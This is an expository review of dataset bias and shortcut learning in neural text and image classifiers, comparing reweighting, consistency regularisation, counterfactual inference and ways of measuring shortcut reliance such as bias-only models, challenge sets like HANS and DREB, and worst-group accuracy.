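# Reducing dataset bias in neural classifiers: reweighting, consistency regularisation and counterfactual inference compared

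## What dataset bias is and where it can be countered

A neural classifier learns from labelled examples to assign one of a fixed set of labels to each input. Dataset bias is a link between some feature of the inputs and the labels that holds in the training examples but not in the task itself. A classifier that relies on this link scores well on test data with the same bias and fails where the link does not hold. Researchers have found such links in text, images and medical data, and have proposed many ways to weaken a model's dependence on them. These methods often reduce accuracy on ordinary data.

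Relation extraction is the task of naming the relation that a sentence states between two entities. One sentence in TACRED, a standard benchmark for the task, describes a farmhand, Bibi, who quarrelled with her co-workers and refused their demands that she convert to Islam. The correct label for the pair "Bibi" and "Islam" is "no_relation", and if anything the sentence implies that Islam is not her religion. *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that IRE, a relation extractor built on the language model RoBERTa, predicted "religion" for this pair, and did so again when every word except the two names was masked. Among the test sentences for which IRE predicted a job title, an employer or a person's origin, more than half produced the same prediction from the names alone.

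Other tasks have their own dataset biases. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open another, the hypothesis. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the hypothesis strongly indicate the contradiction label, whatever the premise. In fact verification, a model checks a claim against evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the language model BERT on the claims alone and still got 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for always guessing the most common label.

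### Bias in the data, shortcut in the model

In *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) define dataset bias probabilistically. They split each input into the attributes that define its class, u, and all other attributes, b. Dataset bias exists when p(u|b) differs from p(u), meaning that knowing b changes the probability of the class even though b does not define it.

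A feature can be strongly linked to a label and still be a bias. In the inference data that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examines, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" has the contradiction label, yet "nobody is in the pool" follows from a premise about an empty pool. Which links count as bias depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of photographs of water birds and land birds, where water in the background is a bias if the aim is to recognise the bird but a proper cue if the aim is to recognise the habitat. Some biases, like this one, exist in the world, while others come from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on pictures of one class. The link between negation and contradiction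 in inference data also comes from collection, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and negating the premise was a quick way to contradict it.

A *shortcut* is the feature through which a model exploits a dataset bias. A bias need not become a shortcut. In MNLI, a large inference dataset, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for the contradiction label, but this alone does not show whether a model trained on MNLI uses the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested this by editing suspected cues out of sentences, keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten cues tested and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa did not depend on the contradiction cues that BERT used.

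Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Learning from Failure* that a bias hurts only when it is easier to learn than the task. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit got 50.3% on test images where colour carried no information, against 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When the network instead had to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, the bias barely reduced accuracy (99.97% against 100%).

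Nam and colleagues call an example *bias-aligned* if the shortcut predicts its label correctly and *bias-conflicting* if the shortcut predicts it wrongly. The Bibi sentence is bias-conflicting because the names point to "religion" but the label is "no_relation".

Suppose a task has two labels, and each input contains a content cue that points to the right label 80% of the time and a shortcut that points to the right label 90% of the time in training. Of 1,000 training examples, 900 are then bias-aligned and 100 are bias-conflicting. The *in-distribution score* is accuracy (or F1, defined below) on test data with the same make-up as the training data, including its bias. A *challenge set* is test data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, for instance because someone has replaced the names in each sentence. A model that follows only the shortcut scores 90% in distribution and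 50% on the challenge set, while one that follows only the content cue scores 80% on both.

Other work uses "spurious correlation", "annotation artifact", "Clever Hans behaviour" and "confounder" for roughly the same problem. "Bias" in this sense differs from social prejudice, although a dataset can contain both.

### The quantities that the methods use

For an input with K possible labels, a neural classifier computes K numbers, the *logits* z_1 to z_K. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities:

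p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

*Cross-entropy* is the loss −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct label. With the logits above, the loss is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is. *Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average loss, with every example counting equally. This objective does not distinguish shortcuts from legitimate cues, so the network can learn either if it lowers the average loss.

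Some methods compare two predictions for the same example, and for this they need a distance between probability distributions. The usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_k P_k log(P_k / Q_k)

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of P and Q, so methods often average the two directions. For P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 in one order and 0.51 in the other. The two predictions may come from two versions of the input, or from two passes over the same input with *dropout*, a training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero on each pass, so the outputs differ slightly.

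Relation extraction is scored with *F1* rather than accuracy, because most TACRED pairs have no relation and a model could be accurate by always answering "no_relation". F1 is the harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), of precision P (the share of predicted relations that are right) and recall R (the share of true relations that the model finds). Micro-F1 pools the counts over all relations, while macro-F1 computes a score for each relation and averages them, so rare relations weigh as much as common ones. Wang and colleagues report 72.7 micro-F1 and 58.8 macro-F1 on TACRED for LUKE, a language model with special representations for entities. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same kind of F1.

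### Three places to intervene

Someone who wants to weaken a shortcut can change the examples, the training loss or the model's outputs.

Changing the examples means balancing, filtering or editing them, and each has risks. Gururangan and colleagues considered keeping only the inference examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, but noted that this can create a new bias. If all contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a cue for them. They add that the problem lies in the mix of examples rather than in any single one. Editing can destroy information that the task needs. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, replaced entity names with generic tokens when training LUKE on TACRED, and micro-F1 fell from 71.1 to 63.6 on the original test set.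 It also fell from 63.8 to 61.7 on a test set with new names, where masking ought to help. Wang and colleagues, however, found that masking raised LUKE's macro-F1 by 2.6 points on a challenge set of sentences whose names point to the wrong relation. Whether a method appears to help can therefore depend on the choice of challenge set.

Methods that change the loss keep the training examples as they are, but change how much each one counts or add a penalty. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. Debiased focal loss and product of experts use a second classifier, a *bias-only model*, which receives only the biased part of the input (for example, the two names), and use its predictions to adjust the main model's training. Consistency losses such as R-Drop penalise differences between two predictions for the same example.

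Changing the outputs requires no new training. CoRE, the method of Wang and colleagues, runs a trained relation extractor once on the full sentence and once on the names alone. It then subtracts a multiple of the names-only scores, and a term for the model's general preference among labels, from the full-sentence scores. This works on models already in use, but *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2025) cautions that a correction after training may not fully undo what the model learned.

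Authors group these options differently. In *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021) contrast "data-level manipulations" with "model-level balancing mechanisms", and place their own method in neither group because it corrects the outputs after training. He and colleagues classify debiased focal loss, R-Drop and CoRE as model-level. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020), "model-level" means pooling several separately debiased models. The grouping used by He and colleagues is the most convenient. *Data-level debiasing* changes the examples a model learns from, and *model-level debiasing* changes the training loss or the outputs without changing the examples.

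### Why example weights sit on the border

Weighting an example more heavily and showing it to the model more often come to the same thing on average. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, set this out for a training set made up of groups. Say group g makes up a share f_g of the data, has average loss V_g, and ought to count with share a_g. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example in the group by a_g / f_g, so the expected loss is

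Σ_g f_g · (a_g / f_g) · V_g = Σ_g a_g V_g

Resampling draws from group g with probability a_g, so the expected loss is directly Σ_g a_g V_g. The expected gradients, which the training algorithm uses to update the parameters, also agree.

In the two-cue case, a trainer might want the 900 bias-aligned examples to count as much in total as the 100 bias-conflicting ones. Reweighting gives each aligned example a weight of 0.56 and each conflicting example a weight of 5. Resampling draws each conflicting example nine times as often as each aligned one.

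Reweighting and resampling differ in gradient noise. Training estimates the gradient from small random batches, and under reweighting a conflicting example appears rarely, but its gradient is multiplied by five when it does. In the variance formulas of An and colleagues, the conflicting group's term has the coefficient a²/f = 2.5 under reweighting and a = 0.5 under resampling. They simulated a one-parameter problem with two minima, in which two groups that should have had weights of 40% and 60% made up 90% and 10% of the sample. The reweighted run started near the better minimum and jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while the resampled run stayed near the better one.

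Do and colleagues found the reverse on biased image datasets, where weighting the loss often beat weighted sampling. They credit the diversity of the data, since heavy resampling repeats a few conflicting examples and drops many aligned ones. They also rescaled their weights so that the largest was 10, because the weights could otherwise have run into the thousands. That probably removed much of the instability that An and colleagues describe. Neither result settles whether weighting or sampling is better in general, but both show that methods that are equivalent on average can still perform differently.

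Many changes to the loss also amount to weighting examples, which makes it harder to separate data-level from model-level methods. Nam and colleagues use generalised cross-entropy, whose gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient with each example weighted by p^q, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. These weights change as the model learns, so no fixed resampling of the dataset can reproduce them. Schuster and colleagues compute their weights once, before training, using only which phrases occur with which labels, so a trainer could apply them either in the loss or by resampling. The simplest convention is to call a weight inside the loss model-level, and a change in which examples the model receives, or how often, data-level.

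### The price of a gain

For anyone choosing a method, the type of method matters less than how many points it gains on the challenge set and how many it loses in distribution. Two of the studies above report both figures. Schuster and colleagues tested their weights on BERT and on ESIM, an older network without BERT's pretraining, while He and colleagues tested LUKE on TACRED and on a version of its test set with new names.

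| Study and model | Method | In-distribution score | Challenge-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, BERT | Phrase-based example weights | 86.2 → 84.6 | 58.3 → 61.6 |
| Schuster and colleagues, ESIM | Phrase-based example weights | 80.8 → 76.0 | 55.9 → 59.3 |
| He and colleagues, LUKE | Debiased focal loss | 70.8 → 65.0 | 44.4 → 48.5 |
| He and colleagues, LUKE | CoRE | 70.8 → 70.0 | 44.4 → 47.9 |

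(The first two rows give accuracy and the last two F1, in per cent.)

The same weights improved both of Schuster's models by about the same amount, but ESIM lost three times as much performance on the original benchmark as BERT. For LUKE, debiased focal loss and CoRE produced similar gains but very different losses on the original benchmark, and neither closed more than about four points of a 26-point gap.

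A gain on one challenge set can come with a loss on another. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, reweighting aimed at word-overlap bias (the tendency to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the premise's words) raised accuracy on the matching challenge set from 63.8% to 69.2% and in-distribution accuracy from 83.5% to 84.2%. But accuracy on a challenge set for surface cues in the hypothesis fell from 73.9% to 70.6%.

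## Measuring the bias before choosing a method

Removing a shortcut often reduces accuracy on ordinary data, so it is worth first measuring how heavily the model depends on one, if at all. The check that takes the least effort is to train a second classifier on only the biased part of the input. Hiding or replacing the rest of the input and recording how the main model's predictions change is more informative. A challenge set measures the dependence most directly, but a badly built one can make a useless method look good.

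### Train a bias-only model

After training a bias-only model on the usual labels, we can compare its accuracy with the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. In the two-cue example, a model that receives only the shortcut scores 90% against a majority rate of 50%.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) applies this check to ten inference datasets. The hypothesis-only model clearly beat the majority rate on six of them. On SNLI, where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to go with image captions, it scored 69.0%, against a majority rate of 34.3%. On another dataset it reached 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6% for systems that used both sentences. On the remaining four it predicted only the most common label.

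The measured bias depends on how capable the bias-only model is. On MNLI, where the majority rate is about 35%, Gururangan and colleagues got 53.9% accuracy from a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got 61.7% from the pretrained language model T5. A weak bias-only model can therefore understate the bias that a strong main model can exploit.

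A high score may also come partly from knowledge of the world rather than quirks of the dataset. Schuster and colleagues separated the two on FEVER, a fact-verification dataset, by training a claim-only network twice. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors, which carry some outside knowledge, and 54.1% with random vectors. The majority rate was 33.3%, so most of the improvement over it came from the wording of the claims.

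A low score from a partial-input model does not show that a dataset is unbiased. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a modified version of SNLI in which each label corresponds to three pairs of code words, with one word of the pair in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. Neither word alone determines the label, so premise-only and hypothesis-only models cannot find the cue, but a model that receives both sentences can reach perfect accuracy. Word overlap is a similar cue in real data, since it cannot be computed from the hypothesis alone. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes that a high score does not identify the cue either.

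### Hide the content, or replace it

A successful bias-only model shows that a cue exists, but the full model may still have learned to use the content. Checking this requires testing the full model. Wang and colleagues tested IRE by masking everything except the two names. For the three relations they examined, IRE's prediction stayed the same in more than half of the cases, and in more than 80% its original prediction was among its top two from the names alone.

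Wang et al. counted unchanged predictions, right or wrong, for one model and three relations, but He et al. later cited this as showing that names alone are enough to predict over half of TACRED *correctly*.

An unchanged prediction is also weaker evidence of shortcut use than it looks. Suppose that the model in the two-cue example always follows the content cue and falls back on the shortcut only when the content is hidden. If the two cues err independently, they agree whenever both are right (0.8 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1), so 74% of predictions would stay unchanged even though the model never uses the shortcut on normal inputs. Counting only bias-conflicting examples distinguishes the two kinds of model better, because a content-following model gives the shortcut's answer on 20% of them and a shortcut-following model does so on all of them.

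Masked sentences are also unlike anything in the model's training data, so its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real inputs. Elazar and colleagues avoid this by replacing the content instead of deleting it. For natural language inference, they take the examples that a model labels entailment or contradiction and replace each premise with one from another random example, five times per example. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its prediction. They call the share of predictions that change *attentiveness*.

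Models trained on MNLI scored between 46.9% and 81.8%. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, scored between 97.6% and 99.5%, even though its answers can be predicted far better from partial inputs than by always guessing the most common one. The size of the bias in the data was therefore a poor predictor of how much the models relied on it.

The replacement test assumes that a random premise makes the pair neutral. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 examples per dataset by hand and found that this held for all 50 in MNLI but only 70% in SNLI, where many captions describe a man or a woman doing something, so a random premise can easily contradict the hypothesis. They therefore dropped SNLI. The test also misses word-overlap bias. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so a model that predicts entailment from overlap will change its answer and score almost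 perfectly.

Editing examples by hand gives a more precise answer but takes more work. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a bias-only or bag-of-words model had labelled correctly and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For example, one premise put a little girl in a green field, which contradicted a hypothesis about riding an ox in a desert. The edited premise moved her to the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. On 300 edited SNLI examples, RoBERTa averaged about 73%, against 91% on the ordinary test set, and a bag-of-words model that received both sentences managed 16%. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but it got only 42% right when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment.

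### Build or choose a challenge set

Challenge sets differ in what they do to the shortcut. Some balance it, so that it carries no information, and others reverse it, so that it points to the wrong label. The distinction matters because a reversed shortcut is still a usable cue. The two-cue example shows this, again with cues that err independently:

| Test data | Model follows the shortcut | Model follows the content | Model answers the opposite of the shortcut |
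|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (shortcut right 90% of the time) | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Balanced (right 50% of the time) | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Reversed (always wrong) | 0% | 80% | 100% |

On reversed data, a model that ignores the content gets the best score. Debiasing methods push a model away from the shortcut, and a method that pushes too far raises its score on such data while making the model worse at the task.

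The quickest way to get a challenge set is to filter the ordinary test set, keeping only the examples that a bias-only model gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues made their hard inference sets this way, using the hypothesis-only word counter, and labelled the remaining examples easy. DIIN, the strongest inference model that they tested, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. *HypoNLI* (2020) filters by word patterns instead of by a classifier's errors. A hypothesis about "a gentleman with no chest hair" counts as hard if its label is entailment, because "no" appears with the contradiction label in 82.7% of cases. Filtering by word patterns makes it clear which cue each hard example goes against.

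Filtering out the examples that a shortcut classifies correctly leaves a hard set in which the shortcut is always wrong. With three labels, a model can rule out the one the shortcut suggests and guess between the other two, which scores 50% rather than 33%. Mislabelled examples also tend to collect in the hard set, since a wrong label is less likely to match the shortcut's prediction.

Accuracy on the hard examples, which the bias-only model gets wrong, does not show how often the full model fails on the easy ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, calculates the difference in accuracy between the full and bias-only models as gains on hard examples minus losses on easy ones. On SNLI, the bias-only model was right on 67.0% of examples. DIIN gained about 24 percentage points by solving 72.7% of the hard examples and lost about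 4 by failing on 6.6% of the easy ones. A debiasing method that increases the gains may also increase the losses, so both need reporting.

Wang and colleagues filtered relation extraction data by the same principle, keeping only the test sentences where the names alone suggest the wrong relation. He and colleagues found that "no_relation" makes up a much smaller share of the filtered set than of the original. This is probably because names alone often lead to a correct "no_relation" prediction, so the filter discards those sentences.

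A method can profit from the changed mix without using the sentences any better. Take a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pairs, of which 200 have a relation and 800 do not. A model finds 140 of the 200 relations and wrongly reports a relation for 10% of the other pairs. Lowering its threshold for reporting a relation raises the finds to 160 and the false reports to 20%. Writing F1 as twice the correct finds, divided by that number plus the false reports and the misses, gives:

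| Mix of test pairs | F1 before | F1 after lowering the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a relation, 800 without | 280 / 420 = 66.7% | 320 / 520 = 61.5% |
| 200 with a relation, 100 without | 280 / 350 = 80.0% | 320 / 380 = 84.2% |

The same change hurts performance on the ordinary mix but improves it on the filtered one. He and colleagues infer the danger from the label counts but do not test how much it affected published scores.

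Another weakness of Wang and colleagues' test set is that it favours their own method, CoRE, because the filter selects sentences on which names-only predictions are wrong and CoRE subtracts the model's names-only scores. CoRE raised LUKE's F1 by 17 points on the filtered TACRED set, but by only 3.5 on a set with new names.

Schuster and colleagues built FEVER Symmetric by hand to balance the cue exactly. For a claim such as "Tim Roth is an English actor" and a sentence confirming it, they wrote a second pair with the same label in which both sentences call him American. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs yields two more with the opposite label, because each claim now conflicts with its evidence. Every claim therefore appears once with each label, so a claim-only model can do no better than 50%. Two annotators who labelled 285 of the pairs agreed with the intended labels in 94% of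 cases.

The set has only 956 pairs, which come from 239 originals, and this limits the differences it can detect. An accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about three points either way, even if one treats the pairs as independent. Schuster and colleagues report gains from phrase-based weights that were also about three points. They drew the originals only from cases that an existing system, NSMN, already got right, and left out the third FEVER label, "not enough info". Crossing also leaves some cues in place. The English claim shares more words with the English evidence than with the American evidence, so word overlap still points to the right label.

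HANS, a dataset that Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019, tests whether natural language inference models rely on word overlap. A program generates the examples from templates, filling slots for nouns and verbs from a word list. One template gives pairs like "The lawyer advised the judge" and "The judge advised the lawyer", where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. Other templates give entailed pairs with equally high overlap. The two kinds are equally common, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap scores 50%.

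Templates can produce many reliably labelled examples that test a single cue, but the sentences are stilted and the set doesn't test for other shortcuts. Scores also vary widely between training runs. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with product of experts from three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.3 points on MNLI and 4.1 points on HANS. A gain of a few points on HANS from a single run is therefore weak evidence of improvement. In their experiments, BERT with ordinary training scored about 52% on HANS, barely above what the overlap rule alone would get, while RoBERTa scored 74.5%.

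**Entity replacement.** He and colleagues built DREB, a challenge set for relation extraction, by changing the names in the TACRED test sentences and in two revised versions of that test set. For each sentence, they draw substitutes of the same type from Wikidata, a public database of entities, so that a person replaces a person, for example. They score the candidates with a *bias evaluator*, a network trained to predict the relation from the names alone, and keep those with little bias. From the remaining sentences, they choose the one with the lowest perplexity under the language model GPT-2, a measure of how improbable the wording is under the model. Because only the names change, the label mix is identical to the original, and a model gains no automatic advantage from lowering its threshold.

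DREB assumes that changing the names in a sentence leaves the relation intact. He and colleagues' plot of sentence embeddings shows that the new sentences are similar to the old ones overall, but it cannot show that each label is still right, and they report no human check of the labels. Filtering for names with little bias may also tend to select unfamiliar names, in which case part of a model's drop on DREB would come from the rarity of the names rather than the loss of a shortcut. DREB also favours methods that train on sentences with swapped names, including He and colleagues' own, because it tests models on the same kind of change.

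**Planted shortcuts.** These sets all target a cue that somebody suspects. With a planted cue, the shortcut is known for certain, so it can be used to check a diagnostic before relying on it. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) inserted the word "honestly" into texts labelled with one of four emotions, with a probability that rose from 0% for "neutral" to 100% for "excitement". A second test set reversed the order of these probabilities. BERT scored 91.4% on the first set and 20.3% on the second, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Because the second set reverses the cue instead of balancing it, the fall exaggerates how badly BERT would do on text without the planted word.

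### Worst-group accuracy

An ordinary test set can reveal a shortcut if the shortcut's value is known for each example. The usual procedure is to form one group for each combination of label and shortcut value, compute accuracy within each group and report the lowest, called *worst-group accuracy*. In the two-cue example, 1,000 test examples with balanced labels fall into two bias-aligned groups of 450 and two bias-conflicting groups of 50. A model that follows the shortcut scores 100% in the aligned groups and 0% in the conflicting groups, so its average accuracy is 90% but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A model that follows the content scores 80% on both average and worst-group accuracy.

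CivilComments-WILDS contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and records which of eight demographic identities each comment mentions. Combining the two labels with the eight identities gives 16 groups. After ordinary training, Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT had an average accuracy of 92.6%, but only 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa had done far better than BERT on HANS, but its worst-group accuracy here was lower, at 55.7%, so a model that resists one shortcut may not resist another.

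Worst-group accuracy needs a shortcut with few values and enough examples for each. With 50 examples in a group and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is almost six points, and taking the minimum over several such groups tends to make the result too low. Entity names take thousands of values, too many to form groups from directly. A practical substitute is to split the test set by whether a bias-only model is right, which gives the easy and hard parts described above. The choice of groups also matters. On MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava treated worst-group accuracy as secondary to HANS because the standard groups, defined by negation, overlapped with the cues their methods aimed to remove.

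### Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

The checks so far only work for a bias that someone already suspects. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's tool, searches for possible biases and then tests whether a given model uses them. A large language model receives batches drawn from 5,000 training examples, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input, such as a check for whether the hypothesis contains a word like "never" or "not". This code can then run over the whole sample.

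On MNLI this gave 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after removing duplicates and faulty code. UNMASK then splits the data in two, tests on one half whether each pattern occurs unusually often with some label, and repeats the test on the other half to filter out chance findings. It then merges patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten highest-scoring ones. These included three versions of word overlap, several kinds of negation, and hypotheses more than one and a half times as long as the premise, which were associated with the neutral label.

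UNMASK tests whether a classifier relies on a pattern. It first takes examples where the pattern points to the wrong label and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the pattern is absent. If it does, one language model edits the pattern out of the text, another checks the edit, and UNMASK measures the change in the classifier's probability for that label. Removing the strongest overlap cue lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 points, and removing negation words lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 left the example's label unchanged.

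UNMASK used sentiment data as a control. Words like "excellent" correlate with positive reviews, but they express the sentiment the task measures, so replacing one with a different favourable wording should change little. UNMASK found ten such patterns in each of two datasets. It could test five in one and eight in the other, and BERT relied on none of those tested.

A negative result from UNMASK is less conclusive than a positive one. The pattern most strongly linked to a label, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test on both BERT and RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as a strong bias that neither model uses. But the average shift they list for this pattern is 7.4 points, close to that of the negation cue, which passed. The pattern occurs in about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples. An edit often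 removes several patterns at once, so each positive shift is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

On CivilComments, UNMASK recovered terms for six of the eight demographic identities, all except "male" and "female", without access to the identity labels. A simpler method that ranks single words by their association with a label found only insults. Methods that need group labels can use groups built from UNMASK's patterns instead of hand-made ones.

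UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a line of code can express, which excludes topic and writing style. Those shortcuts can be strong. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, depending on the label, and BERT's score fell from 73.7% to 18.7% when they reversed the link between style and label.

Shortcuts in images occupy regions rather than words, so measuring them requires different tools. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare three models: the audited model, a reference model trained on data in which a sensitive attribute is roughly balanced across labels, and a model trained to predict that attribute. They compute which parts of each image most influenced each model. They suspect a shortcut where the audited model and the attribute model emphasise the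 same regions, beyond what the reference model explains. Clustering images by these regions found subsets containing a large share of the audited model's errors. The procedure requires a known attribute, such as a patient's sex, so it shows where a suspected shortcut acts and in which images, but cannot find a shortcut that nobody suspects.

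## When removing a bias must cost accuracy

When a shortcut is removed from a model, some loss of accuracy on ordinary data can be unavoidable, because the shortcut may carry information that nothing else in the input supplies. But sometimes the best possible classifier would not need the shortcut, and a debiased model can then improve both on ordinary data and on data where the shortcut fails.

### The best rule for two cues

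In the two-cue example, the content cue is right 80% of the time and the shortcut 90%. Suppose that the two labels are equally likely and the cues are independent given the label. The strength of a cue's evidence is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the cue is right. This is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the content cue and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the shortcut. Because of the independence assumption, the log-odds add when the cues agree and subtract when they disagree.

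| The two cues | Examples per 1,000 | Log-odds for the shortcut's label | Probability that the shortcut's label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 740 | 3.58 | 97.3% |
| Disagree | 260 | 0.81 | 69.2% |

The shortcut's label is more likely to be correct in both rows, so the most accurate in-distribution rule always follows the shortcut. This rule scores 90% in distribution and 50% on a balanced challenge set, while the content cue scores 80% on both. Out of 1,000 in-distribution examples, the shortcut alone is right on 180 and the content cue alone on 80, so switching to the content cue loses 100 correct answers. Any classifier that scores above 80% in distribution must be using the shortcut, so no training method can remove the bias without losing these ten percentage points.

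Now suppose the content cue is right 95% of the time. Its log-odds rise to 2.94, which exceeds the shortcut's 2.20, so the best rule follows the content cue whenever the two disagree. This rule scores 95% on both in-distribution data and the challenge set, so ignoring the shortcut does not reduce accuracy. A model that follows the shortcut still scores 90% in distribution and 50% on the challenge set. It has failed to learn the best rule, and debiasing could raise its scores by 5 and 45 points respectively.

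The trade-off is therefore unavoidable when the shortcut's evidence outweighs the content's on some of the ordinary test inputs. Real tasks probably contain both inputs like these and inputs where the content's evidence is stronger, since some sentences state a relation plainly and others only hint at it. If the content cue were 95% reliable on half of the inputs and 80% reliable on the other half, the best rule would score 92.5% in distribution and 72.5% on the challenge set. The content cue alone would score 87.5% on both, so removing the shortcut would lower in-distribution accuracy by five points.

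Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built something close to the 80% case from real texts. In one experiment they flipped 20% of the labels on film plots (thriller or romance), which limits how accurately the content can predict the label. They then inserted tokens that agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one half of the training data and 90% in the other. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a classifier if its best settings differ between the two halves, which discourages it from using cues of varying strength. Compared with ordinary training, IRM lowered in-distribution accuracy from 81.2% to 79.0%, but raised accuracy from 14.7% to 72.8% on test data where the tokens always pointed to the wrong label.

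Across nine combinations of dataset and bias type, IRM lowered in-distribution accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points and raised accuracy on the reversed data by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Gains look larger on reversed data than on balanced data. The experiments trained only a final linear layer on a frozen language model, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

The same work supports the idea that models rely on the shortcut when the content is weak evidence for the label. The researchers made gender predict profession in a set of biographies during training, then reversed the link at test time. Models trained in the ordinary way averaged 28.3% on pairs of similar professions, such as physician and nurse, and 58.4% on dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse, presumably because the text separated the dissimilar professions more easily.

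### Why training can miss the better cue

When the content cue is right 95% of the time, a network that follows the shortcut also has a higher training loss than it could reach, so the data alone do not explain the result. Nam and colleagues found that a bias hurts only when it is easier to learn than the task, and theorists have since tried to explain what "easier" means.

Networks can ignore a harder cue completely. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) joined an image of a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with each half predicting the label perfectly. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, the easier cue, and larger networks and ensembles did not change this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which recounts these results, finds that the highest-ranked components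 of trained networks do generally respond to the photograph. The harder cue may be present inside a network whose output barely uses it.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description with N examples is

L(rule) + N × (average loss per example in bits)

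where L(rule) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself. With few examples the first term dominates and the simplest rule wins. With many, the most accurate rule wins.

In the two-cue example with a 95% content cue, the average loss is 0.29 bits for the content rule and 0.47 for the shortcut. If the content rule took 1,000 more bits to describe (a made-up figure), the combined length of its description and losses would still be shorter than the shortcut's after about 5,500 examples, so enough data would favour the content rule. With an 80% content cue, the shortcut has the lower loss, and if it is also simpler, its combined length is shorter at every dataset size.

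Marty and colleagues also predict that extra data can do harm. If an unreliable cue is complex but highly predictive, a network learns the robust rule from a small dataset but switches to the unreliable cue when the dataset is large. They tested both predictions on images of digits with a colour cue or a complex watermark. Across their configurations, the dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate cue, whereas real networks blend cues.

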